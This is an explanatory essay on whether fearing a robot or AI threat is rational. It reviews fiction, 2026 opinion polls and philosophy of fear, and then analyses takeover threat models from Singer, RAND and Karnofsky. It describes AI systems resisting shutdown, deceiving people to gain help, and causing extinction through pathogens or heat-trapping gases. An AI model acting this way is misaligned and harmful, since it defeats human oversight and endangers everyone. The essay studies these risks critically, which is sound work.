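# Is it rational to fear a future robot threat, and what would a credible one require?

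## What is the robot threat that people fear, and where does the fear come from?

The robot threat people fear is that the machines they build as servants might one day harm them on a large scale. The idea is older than any working robot. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek wrote the first story of a revolt by "robots" in 1920. For most of the time since, the subject appeared mainly in novels and films. By 2026 pollsters were asking about it, and in one survey nearly three quarters of American adults said they were concerned that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten human survival.

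A robot is a machine, such as a self-driving car or a robot vacuum cleaner, that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of a program. An AI system is software that does tasks requiring intelligence, such as holding a conversation or planning a route. It may control a robot, but the chatbots most people know do not. A humanoid robot has roughly human form, usually with two arms and two legs. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses its actions without a person deciding each one. A bomb-disposal robot that a police officer steers by remote control has almost none, while a car that drives itself across a city has a good deal.

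A real robot's body and program are separable, unlike those of film robots, whose minds usually sit inside their metal skulls and die with them. One company can make the body and another the program, and a single update can change the behaviour of thousands of bodies overnight. The program may even run on a computer in another building, where it would survive the destruction of the body, though the body would be helpless without the radio link. An attacker can also turn a working robot against its owner by breaking into its software. Software can do damage without a body, too. According to ANU Reporter, the magazine of the Australian National University, high-frequency trading algorithms caused the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which took a trillion dollars off the US stock market in 36 minutes. Because body and program are separate, we can infer little about what robots can do with their hands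 from news of a cleverer chatbot, or about what a humanoid can plan from a video of it somersaulting.

### Five different threats

People use the phrase "robot threat" for at least five things, and an argument that settles one of them often leaves the others untouched.

1. Accidents. A machine hurts someone although neither its program nor any person aimed at harm. Sewell (2017), in *From Isaac Asimov to Aimee Mann, 'robophobia' plagues humans*, describes the death of a technician at a Michigan car-parts plant in 2015; in the lawsuit that followed, her husband alleged that a malfunctioning robot had crushed her head.
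2. Deliberate use by people. A government, an army or a criminal uses robots to kill or control others, and the robots work exactly as their users intend.
3. Takeover. AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back. People might survive this, and might even live comfortably.
4. Extinction, the death of every human being. A takeover could end that way, but so could a war in which people never lost command of their machines.
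5. Loss of jobs. This is the worry with the most immediate bearing on ordinary lives, but it is a question for economists, and the case for or against killer machines does nothing to answer it.

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of major institutions, which is far worse than a single death in a factory but short of extinction. Accidents, deliberate use and takeover could each cause one in principle.

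The distinctions between these threats matter most for weapons. In *Sci-Fi AI*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere describes two doomsdays that robot weapons might bring. In the first, the weapons stay under their owners' control and people use them to destroy each other. In the second, which he calls the "bug apocalypse", the weapons get out of control because the AI frees itself, because hackers free it or turn it on its owners, or because somebody wrote bad code. The second doomsday combines three of the threats above. Bad code is an accident that calls for better testing, a hacker is a person deliberately using someone else's robot, and only the AI that frees itself fits the story of a robot revolt.

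### What the machines want in the stories

In *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein assembles a creature from parts of corpses and then abandons him. The creature is articulate and sensitive, and he is not hostile at first. As ANU Reporter retells it, his exclusion from human company torments him until he persuades Victor to make him a female companion. Victor destroys her unfinished, for fear that the pair would breed a "race of devils" and wipe out humanity. The creature, who has already killed once out of bitterness, then takes revenge on the people Victor loves. He acts out of grievance, while Victor has the more modern fear that a made being could multiply without its maker.

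Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, short for "Rossum's Universal Robots", introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. A factory makes the robots from artificial living matter, not metal, and sells them as cheap workers. Governments then arm them as soldiers. A scientist at the factory alters some of them to make them more like people, and those robots lead an uprising that kills every human being except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They rebel because they resent their servitude, despise their idle masters and want to rule. The robots win, but the formula for making them has been burned and they do not know how to make more of themselves.

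Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, found it tiresome that created beings in fiction kept turning on their creators. He called the fear that they must do so the "Frankenstein complex", and treated it as a prejudice that his fictional engineers had to live with. The engineers responded with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Asimov's robots seldom go wrong out of malice. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium for hours because a casually given order pulls it forward exactly as hard as its strengthened law of self-protection pushes it back. In the darker film *I,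 Robot* (2004), a central computer interprets its duty to protect people as a reason to rule them.

Most people now picture the robot threat as the metal skeleton with red eyes from *The Terminator* (1984). In the film's backstory, however, Skynet, a computer network with no body, does most of the killing. Skynet is in charge of American defence, comes to regard all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war. Humanoid machines arrive afterwards to hunt the survivors. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet attacks because its operators panic and try to switch it off. The military analyst P. W. Singer later listed conditions that such a revolt would have to meet.

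LaBossiere finds that robots in fiction mostly rebel from one of two motives. Some are mistreated and rebel for the same reasons people do, like the android "hosts" of *Westworld*, who turn on the tourists who abuse them. Others are military AIs that conclude their makers are a danger and strike first, like the defence computers Skynet and Colossus.

These two claims make very different assumptions. A robot can rebel against mistreatment only if people can wrong it and it minds being wronged. LaBossiere points to a paradox: the commercial dream is a servant with a mind as good as a human's, but such a servant would seem to deserve a human's moral standing, and owning it would then be slavery. His ethical remedy is to treat it well or not to own it. To defend itself against shutdown, a machine would need only an aim and the ability to work out that it will fail in that aim if someone turns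 it off. It would not have to feel anything, and treating it kindly would not remove the threat. So even if the resentful robot of the stage is absurd, that is not a reason to dismiss the fear that a machine would resist being shut down.

These two motives do not explain every fictional robot threat. The computer in *I, Robot* follows a rule further than its makers intended. It has no grievance and is not mainly defending itself. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety", which LaBossiere also discusses, soldiers must wear an identifying device or their own killer robots will attack them as readily as the enemy. The danger to these soldiers comes from the robots' crude way of telling friend from foe, not from any motive. LaBossiere considers a rebellion far less likely than nuclear war or environmental collapse, but thinks it sensible to take precautions against one.

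Many roboticists would like to think that stories caused the fear of robots. Sewell uses the term "robophobia" for an irrational anxiety about robots, and quotes Howie Choset of Carnegie Mellon University on the belief that robots can do whatever humans do: "there's this fear that was sort of instilled by science fiction". Choset was then working to bring robots into American factories and found that the fear made the job harder, so he had a stake in the matter, and he was giving his impression rather than a measurement. Whether a fictional origin would discredit the fear is a separate question.

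### What people say they fear now

Most recent surveys ask about AI, a term the public no longer equates with robots. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI*. Of those adults, 29% said chatbots were the type of technology that first came to mind when they thought of AI, and only 8% named robots or science fiction.

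Several American polls in 2026 covered the possibility that AI could end humanity. YouGov (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how concerned people were about it. A poll by the magazine The Argument, presented in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and a Politico poll, reported in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), measured how likely people thought it was.

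| Poll | When and whom | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April; 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May to 3 June; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico (Landymore) | September; over 2,000 adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds "moderate" or higher, including 17% "almost certain" |
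| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Between 27% and 73% of the public is worried, depending on the poll. Much of that spread probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can be "somewhat concerned" that AI *could potentially* threaten survival and still deny that extinction is likely. Some of the spread may reflect a real change in opinion over the summer, since the Quinnipiac poll followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents. Up to the spring, opinion had hardly changed. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults a nearly identical question in April 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, within a point of the 2026 figures, although AI had changed enormously in between.

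It is also unclear how worried people are. In the poll that Jain presents, just 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. According to Jain's headline, these people don't care. They may doubt that their vote could help, or they may have given the pollster an answer that they don't act on in daily life. Either way, the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how frightened people are from day to day.

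When Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Still, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the YouGov survey, 44% were very concerned about AI leading to the creation of harmful weapons, compared with 63% for deepfakes (fabricated video and audio). Only 3% would trust the military's AI systems more than its human leaders with decisions about deadly force, while 53% would trust the leaders more.

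Chapman University's annual survey of American fears placed AI in the top ten for the first time in 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. These fears are about institutions rather than killer robots. Heavy users of AI worried less, though the data do not show whether using AI reduces worry or people who worry less use it more.

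### Robots as physical things

Surveys offer less evidence of fear of robots themselves, partly because pollsters rarely ask about it. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) lists about seventy fears, but robots are not among them. The survey covered 1,015 adults, according to Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025* (2025). The closest item to robots was the government's use of drones within the United States, which made 31.2% of respondents afraid or very afraid, compared with 35.2% for sharks and 49.2% for AI replacing people in the workforce.

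When pollsters ask people about robots, the answers depend on where the robot would be and what it would do. Semafor reports a nationwide survey by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy in which most people would be comfortable with robots out of sight in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% with robots at the self-checkout. YouGov (2025) found that 38% of American adults were interested in having a household robot, including 52% of those aged 18 to 34 and 26% of those 55 and over. Cleaning floors was the most popular task, and looking after children or elderly people was much less popular. This looks like ordinary caution about an unfamiliar appliance, which differs from the dread in the extinction polls, and the same person can easily hold both attitudes.

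Laboratory work gives some idea of what triggers this caution. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 50 people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed motionless with others. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes the researchers had it interrupt people or press illogical suggestions on them. The researchers recorded how much participants said they trusted the robot, how often its advice swayed their decisions, their brain activity (through a forehead sensor) and their level of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding.

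Errors lowered both trust in the robot and its influence, whether or not it was expressive. Unexpectedly, oxytocin rose in people who dealt with an expressive robot that broke the norms of conversation, and the higher it rose, the less they trusted the robot and the less often they took its advice. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the rise reflected suspicion. With only 50 participants divided between two versions of the robot, that correlation needs repeating. The finding that bad advice reduces trust in a robot is easier to believe, and it suggests that people judge a humanoid partly by its conduct and do not simply recoil from its shape. However, Pepper looks like a toy, and the worst thing it did was behave rudely. The experiment did not test how people would react to a robot strong enough to hurt them, or to one that could almost pass for human, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested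 in 1970 would strike people as eerie.

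## When is it rational to fear a future danger?

Most of the people who told pollsters they were worried about robots have probably never encountered a dangerous one. They fear something that may happen later or never. That alone does not make them irrational, since people sensibly fear floods and cancers that have not affected them yet. A critic who calls a fear irrational may mean that there is no danger, that the fearful person has no good grounds for believing in one, or that being afraid does no good. People arguing about machines often shift between these claims.

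### Three ways to judge a fear

On the standard view in philosophy, fear includes an appraisal of something as dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who comes upon a grizzly bear. The hiker's heart races and he feels a strong urge to run, but he also judges the bear to be dangerous. Other people can call that judgement right or wrong, which they couldn't do with a pain in his back.

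A fear is fitting when its object is dangerous and the fear is in proportion to the danger. A swimmer's fear of a nearby shark is fitting. If the shark is a lifelike replica that harmless marine biologists are steering by remote control, the fear is not fitting, because there is no danger. The swimmer still has good grounds for it, because everything in view suggests a real shark. A fear can also be fitting and well grounded but harmful. In the encyclopedia's example, a person in a burning house panics, ignores the firefighter's directions, runs through the nearest door into the one part of the house without an exit, and dies.

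Feelings can also clash with beliefs. Many people are afraid of flying although they do not believe it is dangerous. Conversely, the voters who think extinction is likely but leave AI off their list of top issues may believe in the danger without fearing it.

A danger can be real even when fearing it does harm. Denying the danger because the fear is harmful is closely related to the moralistic fallacy, which the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named in 2000. As quoted by Yao (2023) in *The good fit*, they define it as inferring that an emotion is unfitting from the claim that it would be wrong or vicious to feel it. One of their examples is a brave warrior in a battle that his side must not lose. It is best that he feels no fear, because fear would not help him fight, but the battle is just as dangerous. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values,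 With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms separates fittingness from usefulness in the same way, noting that an employee may gain by laughing sincerely at the boss's joke even if the joke is weak.

Both sides of the argument about machines can mistake the effects of fear for evidence about the danger. If fear keeps robots out of factories, as the roboticist Howie Choset complained, that is a reason to wish people were calmer, but it is not evidence that the robots are safe. Campaigners make the opposite mistake if they treat the usefulness of alarm as a sign of danger. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in 1979 that people have a duty to seek out fear for future generations through reason and imagination, because the fate of distant people does not move us by itself. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, interprets this as a demand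 to picture such futures deliberately and re-examine one's feelings in their light. On this reading, the exercise is reasonable because people easily overlook dangers they never picture, but someone still has to check that the danger is real.

Yao thinks D'Arms and Jacobson overreach. She draws on an Aristotelian view in which seeing things accurately is part of being good, so what a good person would feel is a guide to what is fitting. But she finds their argument compelling against people who reason simply from the bad effects of a feeling, and it is used here only for that purpose.

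### How likely and how bad?

*A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter 2024) starts from the idea that fear is fitting when harm to something one values has a "non-trivial" probability, meaning above zero and below one. Taken literally, this would make it fitting to fear almost everything. D'Arms points out to Scarantino that people can choke on cherries and that a madman can attack anyone who goes outdoors, yet we don't call cherries or going outdoors dangerous. The harm has to be likely enough and bad enough, and D'Arms doubts that we could say how much is enough without referring to our own tendency to feel fear. A rational alien with no emotions would see risks on a continuous scale, adjust its behaviour smoothly along it, and find the line we draw at "dangerous" arbitrary.

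If D'Arms is right, two people can agree on how probable a machine catastrophe is and how many people it would kill, yet disagree about whether it is frightening, without either being wrong about the facts. D'Arms gives the example of whether heading the ball in soccer is dangerous for children. A government can set laws and budgets without settling such disputes if it reasons as the alien does and spends more on larger risks than on smaller ones.

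Blatter is mainly interested in a puzzle about uncertainty. A broker calls an investor to say that the stock market has crashed, and then the investor's phone dies. The money is already either lost or safe, so the only uncertainty is in the investor's mind, yet the investor clearly has good reason to be afraid. Some of the uncertainty about machines may be of this kind. The design of an AI system could already determine whether people can reliably control it, even if nobody knows the answer yet. If the system turns out to be harmless, that does not mean the people who worried were foolish.

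### "The fear comes from films"

Choset's remark that science fiction instilled the fear of robots doesn't show that the fear is baseless. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) illustrates it with smoking. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that tobacco smoke harms bystanders, and Hitler, who hated smoking, gave money to an institute that studied its hazards. The tobacco industry brought up this history when Western countries later considered smoking bans, but the source of the research did not make smoke any less harmful.

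A belief's history, however, is sometimes logically relevant to evaluating it, as Klement argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a reason in his essay *The Genetic Fallacy*: we trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because we understand the program that searches for it, even though we cannot check all its calculations. We have no comparable reason to trust a film script, because screenwriters choose events that will hold an audience, and a story in which engineers notice a fault and fix it before it hurts anyone would be dull. Someone whose only reason to expect a robot revolt is *The Terminator* therefore has no good reason to expect one, though this does not settle how large the danger is.

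Films probably also raise the estimate. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A well-known story can therefore make an event feel likelier than it is. Anyone whose sense of the risk began with a film needs independent support for it, such as evidence of how real machines behave. Films can also make people underestimate the risk, if they lead people to watch for a metal skeleton when the trouble is in software.

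### "It has never happened"

Robots have never revolted, and no machine has caused a catastrophe of its own accord. How strongly this counts as evidence against a risk depends on how large the risk is. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe had been constant over the about 65 years that factories have used robots.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 65 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 4% |
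| 1% | about 52% |
| 1 in 3,000 | about 98% |

The absence of a disaster so far is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, weak evidence against 1%, and almost no evidence against 1 in 3,000. Yet over 30 years a yearly risk of 1 in 3,000 adds up to about 1%, which would be worth worrying about if the event were bad enough.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed the same. A 1980 factory arm could not have seized power, so its safety record is poor evidence about machines with far greater abilities. If only the last three years of AI systems are relevant, even a yearly risk of 20% would have left a 51% chance that nothing happened. In July 1945 no atomic bomb had destroyed a city, but two did so the next month. The argument from a lack of precedent fails altogether for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to cite one.

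People do rely on this kind of argument, to their detriment. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites research showing that people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. But the lack of precedent also makes it harder to justify fear. Without past cases to count, people who fear a danger have to explain step by step how the harm would come about and give evidence for each step.

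### Probability neglect

Sunstein argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. It differs from the availability heuristic, which leads people to misjudge how likely something is rather than largely ignore the question.

The clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. When the outcome was losing $20, the median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, much as an economist would expect. When it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the median answer rose from $7 to $10, an increase of less than half for a risk 99 times as large.

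Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the description of the cancer was either plain or gruesome. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from about $71 to $194. With the gruesome one, it rose from $133 to $241, a proportionally smaller increase, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The test is better evidence that people are bad at telling small risks apart in general than that gruesome descriptions make them worse at it, since even the students who read the plain description offered less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk.

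Human extinction caused by machines is a highly emotive prospect, so when people tell pollsters how "concerned" they are about it, their answers may reflect how terrible it would be more than how likely they think it is. Probability neglect might help explain why the YouGov figures hardly changed between 2023 and 2026 while AI changed so much, although the figures could also have stayed flat because people weren't following the subject.

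The charge that people neglect probability has limits. People also treat small risks as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt, although the risk adds up over a lifetime of trips. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein presents vivid reminders of past disasters as a remedy for this complacency. He also concedes in *Probability Neglect* that when nobody can assign a probability, people might do well to concentrate on the worst case. Some of the dangers in the debate about machines may well be like that, in which case ignoring the odds is less of a mistake than it was in the shock experiment, where the odds were stated.

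### Why a government may worry more than a citizen

The numbers in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not an estimate of any real danger. Suppose there is a 1% chance, over the next 30 years, of an event that would kill 10% of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 million. The expected number of deaths is 1% of 800 million, which is 8 million, or about 270,000 a year.

The same event poses a much smaller risk to any one person. Someone alive today has a 1% chance of experiencing it within 30 years and, if it happens, a 10% chance of dying in it. Their risk of dying in it is therefore 1 in 1,000 over 30 years, or roughly 1 in 30,000 a year.

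A government that could reduce the 1% risk to 0.9% would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify a large budget. A citizen has almost no way to reduce the risk alone, so constant worry would make the citizen's life worse without protecting anyone. Policy concern can therefore be reasonable even when personal dread is not, and people can consistently vote for strict rules on machines they don't fear in daily life. Sunstein makes the same point with a smaller risk. One person may sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk, but a regulator should not if 200 million people face it, because 400 cases would be expected.

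The figure of 270,000 deaths a year in the example is an average that combines a 99% chance that nobody dies with a 1% chance that 800 million do. A disaster on that scale could also destroy the hospitals, governments and food supplies on which the survivors depend. The expected number of deaths leaves out that further damage, so it may understate the case for precaution. It also depends on the probability used. If the true chance were 0.01%, the expected deaths would fall to 80,000 in total, or fewer than 3,000 a year, and a government could reasonably put many other problems first.

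### Better safe than sorry?

One response to a danger of uncertain probability is to act before its probability is known. This is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, compares several versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under the Wingspread rule, a robot manufacturer would have to show that a machine was safe before selling it.

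The precautionary principle appeals to people partly because they already follow it when they buy smoke alarms and insurance without expecting a fire. Sunstein agrees that even a low risk can justify regulation, and he cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments reacted too slowly to a real danger. But he objects that precautions carry risks too. A ban on driverless cars might prevent the deaths they would cause, but it would also give up any lives they would save by replacing drunk or tired drivers. A rule against every step that might do serious harm would forbid both allowing the cars and banning them, so in its strong form the principle "leads in no direction at all". Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes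 from new technology.

The objection is very damaging to the Wingspread version and much less so to the Rio one, because the Rio version refers to cost-effective measures, and judging cost-effectiveness requires looking at costs. The objection also leaves room for treating some risks as worse than others. Delaying a useful robot by two years does harm, possibly a lot, but people can usually reverse that decision later, which they could not do after a takeover. That difference is a good reason to give up more to prevent a takeover, though it does not settle how much more. A ban that let many people die while they waited for a treatment would also be irreversible for them.

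### Pascal's mugging

Reasoning from expected deaths also has a weakness, because a sufficiently huge disaster can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Yudkowsky named this problem in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging* and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres. Pascal values the money at one happy day. The mugger says that he has magical powers and can repay Pascal with as many happy days as he likes. He gets Pascal to put the chance that he would keep any such promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. He then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

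The stakes are finite throughout, so Pascal cannot blame the paradoxes of infinity. Nearly everyone agrees that he should have kept his money, but not on which step was wrong. One suspicious step is when he agrees to a single probability for every promise, however large. Earlier in the dialogue, he more sensibly thinks the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability falls as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer, but it is hard to show that the probability must always fall that fast. In a later dialogue, Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer. Instead of magic, he relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it.

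Rejecting every argument from a small probability would go too far. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, points out that people accept such arguments in ordinary cases such as voting, where one ballot is very unlikely to decide the result. But a voter can estimate this probability from the polls and the size of the electorate. Pascal has no evidence for his figure of one in 10 quadrillion and gives it only because he is unwilling to say zero.

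Worriers reason like the mugger if they argue that extinction would be so terrible that even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of it should dictate policy. Someone with good evidence for a 1% chance is not making that mistake, since people insure their houses against smaller risks. Philosophers have not agreed on where between those two probabilities the reasoning stops being sound. A worrier would do better to look for evidence about the probability than to imagine a larger disaster, since the mugger can always imagine one too.

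## What would a machine takeover require?

One way to judge how likely a machine takeover is is to list what would have to go wrong and look for evidence on each item. The estimate also depends on how the items are related and whether all of them are necessary. Suppose a takeover has four conditions, each with an even chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 6%. But if one of them, such as the creation of a machine far cleverer than people, would bring about the other three, the chance is closer to 50%. And if the conditions are independent but one is unnecessary, including it halves the estimate.

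### Singer's four conditions

When a new *Terminator* film came out in 2009, the magazine Slate asked the military analyst P. W. Singer whether a revolt like Skynet's could happen. In *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, Singer (2009) answered that four conditions would have to hold.

1. The machines would need a survival instinct or a will to power. Singer saw no reason for armies to supply one, since they buy robots in order to lose them in place of soldiers. As one officer told him, when a robot dies "you don't have to write a letter to its mother".
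2. The machines would have to be more intelligent than people and have no good human qualities, such as empathy or ethics. Singer thought the intelligence possible but far from certain (his robot vacuum cleaner could not get out from under the sofa), and he pointed to engineers who were trying to build the good qualities in.
3. Robots would have to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help. The Global Hawk, a spy drone, could take off by itself, fly 3,000 miles, stay in the air for 24 hours and land again, but people still had to refuel it, mend it and update its mission.
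4. People would have to lack any working fail-safe, meaning a device or rule that brings a machine to a harmless state when something goes wrong. Singer hoped that a generation raised on *Terminator* films would see the use of one.

Singer also raised the obvious objection that a superintelligent machine would find a way round all of these barriers. Skynet, for instance, blackmails people into doing what it needs and rewrites its own software. If the objection is right, the four conditions are not independent, and the list is much less reassuring than four separate obstacles would be. But anyone can claim that an imaginary superintelligence could do anything. The objection becomes useful only when someone specifies how a machine would get round a particular barrier, so that others can check whether anything like that method exists.

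Singer thought *The Matrix* a better guide than *The Terminator*, because people already live inside a web of technology that few of them understand. Why would machines need to plot a takeover, he asked, "when we already can't do anything important without them?" But depending on machines doesn't mean being ruled by them. People can do very little without electricity, but the grid has no aims and they can rebuild it as they like. Dependence matters to a takeover mainly because it makes machines harder to stop safely. A hospital that cannot treat patients without a machine cannot safely turn it off, even if the switch works.

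### The RAND study of extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed, and they counted nothing short of the death of every human being. Michael Vermeer explained the results to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

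The hypothesis held up best for nuclear war. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would make less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But they thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The team could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, and did not rule it out.

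The last case was heating the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone even if an AI sped it up, since people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team was unsure what part AI would play.

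From the three cases the team drew four things that an AI would need in order to exterminate people:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four, but thought it plausible that someone could build an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He prefers measures that would be worth taking anyway, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research.

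Vermeer's summary, that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible, is fair. Still, the team was testing the claim that nobody could describe a conclusive threat, and of their three cases, one supported the claim, one was undecided and one came close to refuting it. The heating case is reassuring mostly because it would be so hard to hide. Producing hundreds of megatons of a chemical would require a large industry, and inspectors could find both the factories and the warming. The figure of 800,000 survivors is also less reliable than it looks. The Sociable reports that the team accepted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

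### Would a conqueror have to kill everyone?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, replied that RAND's standard was too strict. People who seize power rarely do so by killing all their future subjects. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in 8,000 of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction whenever and however it chose. The group also complained that a machine much cleverer than its opponents would not be limited to the three methods they had thought of.

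The point about control is correct. The RAND study's evidence that people are hard to exterminate does not show that they are hard to rule.

But the Dutch example makes ruling people look too easy. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when a German army was already in the country. The occupiers then governed through Dutch officials and police, and Allied armies drove them out five years later. The occupation was reversible, so it did not amount to a takeover. To rule permanently, an AI would need an equivalent of the German army, and there would have to be no free country left that could liberate its subjects. To cause extinction, it would also need a reason to kill them, and it would have a good reason not to while it lived off their work. So the reply shows only that a takeover would be easier than extinction.

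The objection about unforeseen methods is valid to a point, because examining three cases cannot prove that every method would fail. But a method that nobody has described is not evidence of danger. An argument that relies on one has the same problem as Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger can always promise more.

Much of this quarrel arises because the two sides are arguing about different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human power as separate endpoints, each of which needs its own argument. Someone who predicts extinction must explain how a disaster would start, why nobody would stop it, why no group would adapt, and why the survivors would not recover.

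### Which conditions are necessary, and for what?

Both lists include a motive and the ability to operate without people. Singer adds superior intelligence and the absence of fail-safes, while the RAND team adds control over physical systems and the ability to deceive. Several of these conditions are stricter than necessary.

**Motive.** Any aim that a shutdown would frustrate could give a machine a reason to resist being turned off, even without a survival instinct. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* mentions self-preservation among the warning signs that researchers have found in advanced AI models. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, whether a system seeks power depends on its design and the constraints around it, so a capable AI will not necessarily do so. Bad code or a person's order would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even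 if the machine had no motive.

The RAND team are probably right that nobody could carry out their three scenarios by accident. A takeover might still lead to extinction without anyone intending it, if the machines in charge were indifferent to people and used up the land and energy that people need. People have wiped out many species this way.

A takeover might not require superhuman intelligence if there were enough AI systems. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers a first AI system that can do everything a person working remotely can do, but nothing more. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that its makers could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to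 rent more computers.

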